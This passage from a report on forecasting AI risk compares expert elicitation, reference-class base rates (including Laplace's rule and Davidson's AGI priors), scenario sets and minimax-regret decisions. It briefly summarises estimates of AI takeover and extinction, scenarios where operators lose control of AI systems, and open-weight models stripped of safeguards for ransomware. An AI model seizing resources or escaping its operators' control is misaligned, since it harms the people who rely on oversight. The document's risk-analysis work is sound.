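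*Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus* (Gorelova, Rysankova and colleagues, 2023) shows how fragile the answers of a small panel can be. The thymus is the organ in which certain immune cells mature, and some children with DiGeorge syndrome are born without one. The artificial version has so far been tested only in mice. Panel members had to meet strict conditions. Clinicians, for instance, needed at least 12 years of practice and two periods of training or work abroad. Hospital departments nominated 26 people, of whom 14 met the conditions and eight took part.

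The eight experts answered four questions twice in one sitting. First they placed 20 crosses on a chart, each worth 5% probability, and then they divided 100% among four wide intervals. The two sets of answers differed by more than chance would easily explain on two questions, how many patients the artificial organ would help and how many it might kill. Everyone used the methods in the same order, so second thoughts may account for part of the difference. An official who had seen only one set would not have known that the same experts could give different answers.

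The fourth question had a known answer, a 73% survival rate after existing transplants. One expert who met every condition gave an answer so far off that Gorelova and colleagues repeated their analysis without that person. Some protocols go further and use questions with known answers, called seed questions, to decide how much weight each expert gets.

Companies with treatments for very rare diseases face the same shortage of experts when they apply to NICE. *How Has Structured Expert Elicitation Been Used To Provide Evidence* (Robert and Lakhanpal, 2025) examined 27 submissions, all of which used expert evidence. Interviews appeared in 81% of them, surveys in 59%, advisory boards in 33% and Delphi panels in 26%. The paper counts all of these as structured elicitation, but an interview or a board meeting need not produce a probability. NICE's committees mostly accepted the evidence when it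 supported central quantities such as QALYs, and were less receptive when it concerned wider effects, such as those on patients' families.

*Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* (Griffiths, Dunning and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to save the demanding methods for the few numbers that could change the decision and to use quick surveys for the rest. It recommends disclosing experts' conflicts of interest but not excluding people because of them, since excluding every specialist with ties to industry might leave nobody to ask. AI has a similar difficulty, because many of the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them.

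### What 272 AI experts said

The largest recent exercise of this kind on AI is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk, and 214 of them completed every round.

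The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. They spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks, and then assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

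| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, no new protections | With pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. With them, every risk still had at least 5%.

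These figures are hard to use in a decision about a particular capability. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as "catastrophic", and so would a pandemic that killed a million people. The first two categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" protections short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

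The study pools the experts' estimates by taking the mean. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so a minority with very high estimates could account for a good part of the 21.5%. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how much that mean might change with another sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. They describe the results as a summary of belief. The study is useful as a ranking of what specialists worry about, but a regulator shouldn't put its 21.5% into a cost calculation.

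### Knowledge the panel does not have

Sceptics object that no procedure can extract knowledge that nobody on the panel has. This is true, and a larger panel helps less than one might expect. If experts have read the same papers and tried the same models, they will share some of their mistakes, and averaging removes only the mistakes they don't share. When n experts have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average, as a fraction of one expert's, is

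ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts' estimates reduces the variance to 55% of a single expert's, and averaging 272 reduces it to just over 50%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first ten. Adding a different kind of expert, with different reasons for being wrong, would help more than adding another hundred of the same kind.

Analysts can reduce the problem by asking experts about things they have some experience of. A laboratory teacher may have no idea when AI will make biological weapons easier to build, but one who has watched hundreds of students attempt a particular procedure can say where they usually fail. Bojke and colleagues recommend asking questions like this, about quantities an expert could observe directly, though someone still has to work out what the answers imply for the danger itself.

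Soares and colleagues accept in the ISPOR report that elicitation may not be worthwhile when experts know too little to narrow the range, as with the infection rate of a new virus. They add that the analyst should also consider the risk of not asking. If three experts still give estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30% after a full discussion, the official has learned that even the people best placed to judge don't know the probability. Their disagreement is a poor basis for choosing a single figure, but a strong reason to pay for a test that could show which estimate is closest.

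## Reference class forecasting: start from similar past cases

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster first collects past cases that resemble the current one (the *reference class*) and counts how often the outcome occurred among them (the *base rate*). The forecaster then considers what is special about the company behind the project, such as its staff, computers or last model, and how far to adjust the base rate in response. Two experts who give the same project a 0.1% and a 30% chance have probably both started with those details instead.

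The main argument for starting from similar past cases comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they separated "singular" information about the case at hand from "distributional" information about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot is singular information and the sales of other novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

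Construction plans often go wrong because planners consider possible setbacks one at a time. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are 20 possible setbacks, each with an independent 5% chance, a planner may reasonably dismiss each one, but the chance that at least one happens is 64%. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar buildings usually take instead of listing setbacks. Forecasters now call this the *outside view*, and call reasoning from the details of the case the *inside view*.

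### Correcting a forecast with past cases

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate their procedure with book sales. An editor picks a class of similar books and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. The editor then makes an intuitive guess about the new manuscript, 12,000 copies, and estimates how good such guesses are. Given two manuscripts, this editor expects to pick the better seller 80% of the time. A rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of the distance between the average and the guess:

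4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

Knowing the details of a particular case narrows the range of likely outcomes surprisingly little. For example, if the correlation between predicted and actual book sales is 0.4, the range for one book should still be 92% as wide as the range for its whole reference class.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a version of the method for public works. The planner chooses a class of finished projects and ranks them by the percentage by which each one's final cost exceeded its estimate. The funder then decides how much risk of going over budget is acceptable. If the funder accepts a 20% risk, for example, the planner raises the new project's estimate by the percentage that would have covered the overruns in 80% of the past projects. The planner can adjust the result if the new project is clearly riskier or safer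 than the others, though any adjustment may reintroduce some of the optimism that the method is meant to correct.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives Flyvbjerg's figures for railways. Adding 40% to the cost estimate leaves a 50% chance of an overrun, and adding 68% leaves a 10% chance. A line estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.4 billion or £1.68 billion, depending on which risk is acceptable. Traditional estimates often add a flat 10%, according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a UK government report.

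Cost forecasts for large projects need some correction. Cantarelli and colleagues list average cost overruns of 157% for the Olympic Games, 96% for dams and 73% for IT projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, cites a finding that British officials had underestimated the capital costs of large public procurements by an average of 38%.

It is less clear that this particular correction works best. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies, and most of the comparisons among them favour it. For example, its forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey were closer to the final costs than the original estimates were. But it offered no clear gain for Icelandic roads, where forecasts were already fairly accurate, and a long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed, it would have stopped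 some bad ones but also some that were worth building. One favourable study compared British projects with American ones, so other differences between the countries may explain its result.

### When the event has never happened

Railway planners can look at many past railways, but an unobserved capability has no past cases by definition. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that an expert predicting something like the date of a cure for leukaemia has to rely on singular information alone, meaning evidence about the particular case.

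They also suggested getting round it, for some problems, by forecasting a different quantity. Two new products may be too different to compare on cost, but an analyst can still compare how far each went over budget. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a similar solution for fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, in which the analyst uses other kinds of project that were equally new and complex.

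The AI Office could try this with the timelines that companies estimate under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is still too new, but after some years the Office should have a collection of these estimates and their errors. If models had usually arrived in half the predicted time, an official could halve the next prediction, even for an ability that no model had shown.

A forecaster can also estimate an event's chance from the fact that it has not happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. His *rule of succession* assumes that an event has the same unknown chance every year, and that at the start every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as starting with two imaginary years on record, one with the event and one without. After n real years without the event, the record contains one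 event in n + 2 years, so the chance for next year is 1/(n + 2).

The chance of another year without the event is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance for the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiply m of these fractions together and almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m years is therefore

m/(n + m + 1)

Suppose no AI system had shown a particular ability by the end of 2025. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting from that year gives 70 years without the ability, and the chance that it appears in the next decade is 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or 12%. But a forecaster might prefer to start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and much of the field took up the methods behind today's models. That gives 14 years without the ability,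 and the chance rises to 10/(14 + 10 + 1), or 40%.

Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI can reach these different answers because they disagree about whether a failure in 1970, on a computer far weaker than a modern phone, is evidence of how hard the task is now.

The unit of time can also matter. Over 70 years, counting in months changes the 12% only to 12.5%. But for an ability that companies have pursued for one year, the rule gives a 33% chance for the coming year if the forecaster counts in years and 48% if they count in months.

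### A less extreme starting point

Davidson (2021) argues in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that Laplace's rule has a more basic fault, which is that its first estimates can be much too high. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast, and an estimate that starts much too high will still be too high after decades of failure.

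Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance for the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. (Davidson also lets the forecaster vary how quickly failures lower the estimate. This formula uses Davidson's preferred setting.) For the decade after 2025, the results are:

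| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-year chance is low, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. The dispute is then over which first-year chance to use. Davidson favours a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, but the answer still varies sixfold across that range when counting from 1956.

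That range comes from four reference classes, which Davidson weighs by their relevance to AGI. The most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and suggests an optimistic figure of 1/50 and a cautious figure of 1/300, which allows for the failures missing from the list. Well-known mathematical conjectures have the best data but probably the least in common with AGI. Each has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that Davidson puts the chance below 1/130.

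The last class is a check on the method. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and a forecaster who gave each a high chance of success would be predicting implausibly many inventions in a short time. Davidson takes this as a reason to keep the estimate below 1/100.

The forecaster can also count researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. Spending on AI has grown fast, so the coming decade will contain far more research and computing than an average past one. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' working years and 15% using computing power. Davidson combined these with weights chosen by intuition to get a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

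Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak, and the framework by design leaves out evidence of how close AI already is to the goal. In the calendar-year calculation, the rapid progress since 2021 therefore counts only as more years of failure, which slightly lower the estimate. Such an estimate is a *prior*, a starting point for someone who has yet to look at what AI systems can do, and an official who stopped there would ignore most of the evidence.

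### What powerful newcomers have done before

A forecaster might also want a base rate for what happens after AGI arrives. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects classes for the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction, or take control of resources that people would otherwise have had. The figures bearing on catastrophe over 50 years differ enormously:

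| Reference class | What the analyst counts | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | close to 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | An incident that kills everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
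| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The reference class with the highest mean is what humans have done to other animals, including the large species that died out soon after people reached their habitats. Arguments about AI risk often use this analogy, but AI might differ from a species in important ways, and biological causes of extinction may have no equivalent in software.

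No invention has ended humanity, so the second figure depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumption. Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule that begins with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After n harmless inventions, it gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of being fatal. Sorting history into seven kinds of threatening invention gives 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than a record free of bridge collapses would be, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction.

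Freitas-Groff's figures for control of resources are mostly higher. Governments and companies, which are in some ways more capable than any individual, control an average of 20% of resources on various measures. Simple extrapolations of automation put AI's share of the economy between 34% and 69%. Freitas-Groff reports a weighted mean of 30.5% for these extrapolations, but a weighted mean can't be lower than every figure it averages, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

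The overall estimates are a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and AI control of between 5% and 60% of current human resources. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and says others should adjust the numbers. The ranges are too wide to settle a decision about safeguards, but they are evidence against the view that history makes the danger either negligible or nearly certain.

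### How often technology jumps ahead

An official preparing for a new capability may worry most that it will arrive well before the trend suggests. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in progress in 38 trends from the history of technology, such as the height of buildings and the length of bridges (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The team measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

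AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. The share rises to 39% when jumps from less certain trends are included. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, were fairly smooth.

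On average, each trend had a clear jump worth a century of progress about once in a thousand years, or a 0.15% chance in any 18 months. At that rate, an evaluator who tracked 50 unrelated abilities would have about a 7% chance of seeing at least one such jump in that time. The true rate for ordinary technologies may be lower, because the team mostly chose trends that looked likely to jump. But the study also ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress, and the official in the opening example would be in trouble if the dangerous model came just one year early.

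Some of the jumps had gradual causes. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but they could not cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best ships, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. Grace thinks someone watching the trends could have predicted a similar jump from long-range missiles. An AI system might likewise improve steadily at every step of a dangerous task but be of little use to an attacker until it could do the hardest step.

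### Choosing the class that suits you

All these numbers depend on what the forecaster counts as similar. For example, a thatched house next to a fire station belongs both to the class of thatched houses, which may burn down often, and to the class of houses near fire stations, which may burn down rarely. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. He notes that people usually see it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. An expert who says "5%" without mentioning any class therefore still faces the problem.

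*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, such as insurers, but cannot solve it for a single case. The tools would therefore not solve it for an official deciding about one new capability.

In arguments about AI, people answer one reference class with another, which critics call "reference-class tennis". Someone who is relaxed about AI points to asteroids and other alleged threats, with a mean of 0.005%. Someone who is worried points to the fate of other species, at 6.7%, more than a thousand times higher. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people use the outside view to end conversations. Someone who believes the method works even when it feels wrong can dismiss every objection as mere intuition. Convergence Analysis, a research group, sees no clear reference class for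 many questions about existential risk from AI.

Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that forecasters should use several, weight them openly and treat the spread of answers as a sign of how uncertain the matter is. Anyone can then see which assumption produces a high or low number. For example, someone who averages just the two classes from the tennis match can get an answer below 0.1% only by giving the comparison with other species less than about 1.4% of the weight. Giving it so little weight is a strong claim, which they should have to defend.

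The spread covers only the classes that somebody thought of, so the real uncertainty may be wider. The weights, though, can be updated with evidence. Davidson gives each version of the model a starting weight, then shifts weight away from versions under which the continued absence of AGI was unlikely. If a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a first-year chance of 1/300, Laplace's rule should have less than 2% of the weight after 70 years without AGI. The chance of going that long without AGI was only 1.4% (1/71) under Laplace's rule, compared with 81% (299/369) under the alternative. We can't yet use the same test to choose between asteroids and other species, because both comparisons concern what happens after AGI arrives.

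### One superforecaster's reasoning

Skilled forecasters rarely stop at a base rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mayland is a superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

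Mayland began with the Clay Institute's rules. The Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to be recognised by the end of 2027, so Mayland put the chance of recognition by then at only 2%.

Then he looked for a base rate. At the time of his forecast, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since the institute announced the prizes in 2000, and the interviewer suggested a rate of one every 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prizes, about 100 years on average. The interviewer's rate implies about an 18% chance of a solution in any five-year period. Counting the full age of all seven problems gives roughly 700 problem-years, and one solution in that time implies about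 a 4% chance that any of the remaining six will be solved in five years.

Both rates describe mathematicians working almost entirely without AI. Mayland considered AI's results on mathematical tests as another reference class but did not know how relevant they were, since the prize problems require deep thought over very long periods. He also tried to allow for the possibility that a problem people find extremely hard is relatively easy for a machine.

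The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He also did a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why, and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. He settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median for 2030 was about 20% among both the experts and the superforecasters on the institute's panel. Mayland suspected that some of them had not seen Hassabis's remark or had given more weight to the Clay Institute's rules.

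His 40% was more than double the higher of the two base rates, and much of the difference came from one executive's statement about his own company. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure would have required him to also check how often similar statements by the heads of technology companies had come true.

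## Scenario analysis: prepare for several futures without forecasting one

Scenario analysts describe a few distinct ways the future could go and look for policies that would work tolerably well in all of them. They usually don't say how likely each future is, because they would rather give no probability than one nobody can defend. An official who took their advice would ask what the AI Office could do if a dangerous new model appeared next month, instead of asking whether the chance of one is 0.1% or 30%.

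*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns against preparing only for the most likely danger. It gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

Scenario analysis began as a way to study nuclear war between two countries that both had the weapons, an event with no reference class. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the think tank RAND, which advised the US Air Force, wrote out step by step how such a war might begin and what might remain afterwards, so that planners would have to face details they preferred to avoid.

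Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Shell, whose managers in the early 1970s were counting on plentiful cheap oil. His team described futures in which the producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. In late 1973 that happened, and prices roughly quadrupled within months. Business writers usually credit the scenarios with helping Shell adapt faster than its rivals, although a single case can't prove it. Wack also judged some futures more likely than others, even without putting numbers on them. He argued that the future the managers expected would take several miracles at once.

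### Building a set of scenarios

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two uncertainties, give each two extremes and write a story for each of the four combinations. For AI-assisted hacking, an analyst might ask whether models improve quickly or slowly, and whether a few companies control the best ones or anyone can download them. Four futures are few enough for people to remember and argue about. But a group that picked these two questions could easily miss other possibilities, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

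*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, allows for more uncertainties. The analyst lists the parameters that matter, gives each a few possible values and discards the combinations that contradict themselves. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Nobody can read that many, so the analyst checks values two at a time. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten parameters and 25 ways to combine their values, so there are 1,125 pairs to check. Rejecting one contradictory pair, such as a worldwide chip shortage and cheap computing for everyone, removes all 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations that contain it.

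Usually far too many combinations pass the consistency check, so someone has to choose a handful. They need more than consistency to choose, because a consistent future can still be very unlikely.

### Two sets of British scenarios

British government scientists wrote AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) covers five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Combining two extremes for each uncertainty gave 32 possible scenarios. Staff cut these to 13 by testing the outcomes against each other, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

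The writers left out anything the UK government might do, so that a department could add its own policy and think through what would change. They also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts they consulted thought a good outcome would need government action.

The revised set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), now separates job losses from how widely people use AI, making six uncertainties in total. It sorts the scenarios into three levels of capability. In a slowdown, AI beats people at only a minority of mental tasks, though these include programming and cybersecurity. If current trends continue, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks and can finish some jobs that would take an experienced worker a month or more. In a take-off, automated AI research speeds up progress, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks.

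The table compares the two sets, with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2026 scenario | Level | Nearest 2023 scenario | Capability, 2023 → 2026 | Security, 2023 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowdown | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
| Open Frontier | Slowdown | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continuation | None | new: 3 | new: 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continuation | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 5 → 4 |
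| Take-Off | Take-off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 4 → 1 |

Augmented Growth, in which AI is mostly safe and the economy booms, corrects for the pessimism of the first set of scenarios. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes became part of Take-Off and helped lower that scenario's security score.

A capability score of 1 does not mean the same ability in the 2026 set as in the older one, because in the 2026 set even a 1 means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn, for example, has a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

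Open Frontier may be the most useful of the five scenarios for an official worried about dangerous capabilities. It has the lowest capability score, yet criminals and governments launch frequent AI cyberattacks, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems. The danger comes largely from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Slow Burn has the same level of capability, but defences mostly keep up, so an official who forecast only capability could not tell the two futures apart.

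The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios to test its plans. It assumed high capability, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each one further into the future. Staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were believable and what might go wrong. This gave the department a common way to compare effects on patients, staff and care. But it dropped both slowdown scenarios, which a hospital planner might also want to prepare for. In one, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and in the other, attackers generally outpace defenders.

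The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but its general findings still give departments judgments of probability, without numbers. For example, it says that AI systems "will likely" act more autonomously by 2030, and it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the market.

### Five European scenarios with ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one developer dominates. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

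Staff at the Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios by morphological analysis. They started with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed important and fairly independent of each other. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, for 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. They discarded futures in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is under a year, unless countries have agreed to develop AI together. They grouped the rest into about ten stories and spent several months revising them with 20 outside experts, none with direct ties to industry.

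The first draft of Arms Race assumed that competition between states would lead to open conflict. Some expert reviewers expected a long, tense standoff instead, so the Centre wrote an ending for each outcome.

In Plateau, companies run short of good training data, and in 2027 the leading one gambles on a final, enormous training run. If it disappoints, investors pull out, but people keep using cheap and helpful AI. If it works, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December outsiders have removed its safeguards, and many ransomware attacks follow. Civil society groups had called for regulation, but European governments relied on open models in public services and saw little reason to restrict them. The two endings show an official that a lot could depend on one technical result and that the warning might come late.

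The Centre's staff left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. They did not think such futures unlikely, but they wanted to keep the set small and judged that policymakers needed the misuse scenarios more. Testing a ban on open-weight models against this set would therefore make the ban look better than it should, because the set has no future in which the ban has serious downsides and prevents nothing.

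The Centre considered giving a likelihood for each future but decided against it. It wanted readers to discuss each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than which future was most probable.

### AI 2027, a scenario meant as a forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. Although it has two endings, it is a single dated story that its writers meant as their best guess. During 2027, AI systems at an imaginary company called OpenBrain fully automate its programming and then become superintelligent, meaning vastly more capable than people. Kokotajlo predicted at the time that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

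Many readers took the date to be firmer than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was the writers' most likely single year for AGI, not their median, the year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving. Someone can give 2027 a 25% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

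By January 2026 the medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, but they then began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

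A larger change came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI systems more useful to a company than a team of the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group was responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that most of the acceleration came from AI itself. If METR is right, that acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The estimate is also evidence against the Plateau scenario, in which progress has levelled off by late 2026.

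A scenario with dates can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. The chapter on early 2026, about automated programming, had held up well, but not the next one, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority.

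An official who planned around the team's changing dates would have relaxed during 2025 and hurried in 2026, which is a problem when safeguards take years to build. But the team could correct itself because it had committed to dates and probabilities. The British scenarios started without probabilities, so nobody can say how far they have shifted since June 2026.

### Choosing a policy by regret

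A planner with several scenarios still has to choose one policy. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that requires estimates of how bad each policy's outcome would be in each scenario, but not of how likely each scenario is. The *regret* of a policy in a scenario is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best available policy for that scenario. Savage's rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

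A hypothetical hospital group with old software can rebuild its systems for €40 million or patch them for €10 million. In a slowdown, attacks do no serious damage either way. If AI progress continues, attacks cost the group €10 million after a rebuild and €110 million after patching. In a take-off, attackers get through either way and do €300 million of damage. The table gives total costs in millions of euros, with regrets in brackets.

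| Policy | Slowdown | Continuation | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 40 (30) | 50 (0) | 340 (30) | 30 |
| Patch | 10 (0) | 120 (70) | 310 (0) | 70 |

Minimax regret favours rebuilding. Minimising the worst total cost would favour patching, because €310 million is less than €340 million, but that result depends entirely on a future in which neither policy stops the attacks. Minimax regret is the more sensible rule here because it leaves out damage that no choice could have prevented.

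The planner's choice still depends on probability, however. Rebuilding saves €70 million if progress continues and wastes €30 million otherwise, so on average it pays only if the chance of continuation is above 30%. Hospitals that follow the rule act as if they believed the chance was that high. If they had good evidence that it was only 5%, the rule would lead them to waste money.

The rule has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option the hospitals reject can reverse their choice between the other two. Suppose someone suggests returning to paper records, at a cost of €200 million in every scenario. In a take-off, paper would now be the best policy, so the regret there becomes €140 million for rebuilding and €110 million for patching. The largest regret for paper is €190 million, in a slowdown. Under minimax regret, the hospitals would now choose patching instead of rebuilding.

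Mengesha and colleagues suggest applying several ranking rules to the same scenarios. They rated measures that a government might need in an AI crisis, and under most rules the same two ranked near the top: mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a model's deployment in 32%. If several rules agree on a measure, officials can start work on it before they settle which rule to use. But this was a pilot in which the team had rated only 13 of its 65 measures, none more than twice, and the team does not put much weight on the ranking.

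### When a good story is less likely than a dull one

Every detail added to a story can only make it less probable, but it often makes the story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols,

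P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the last term can't exceed 1.

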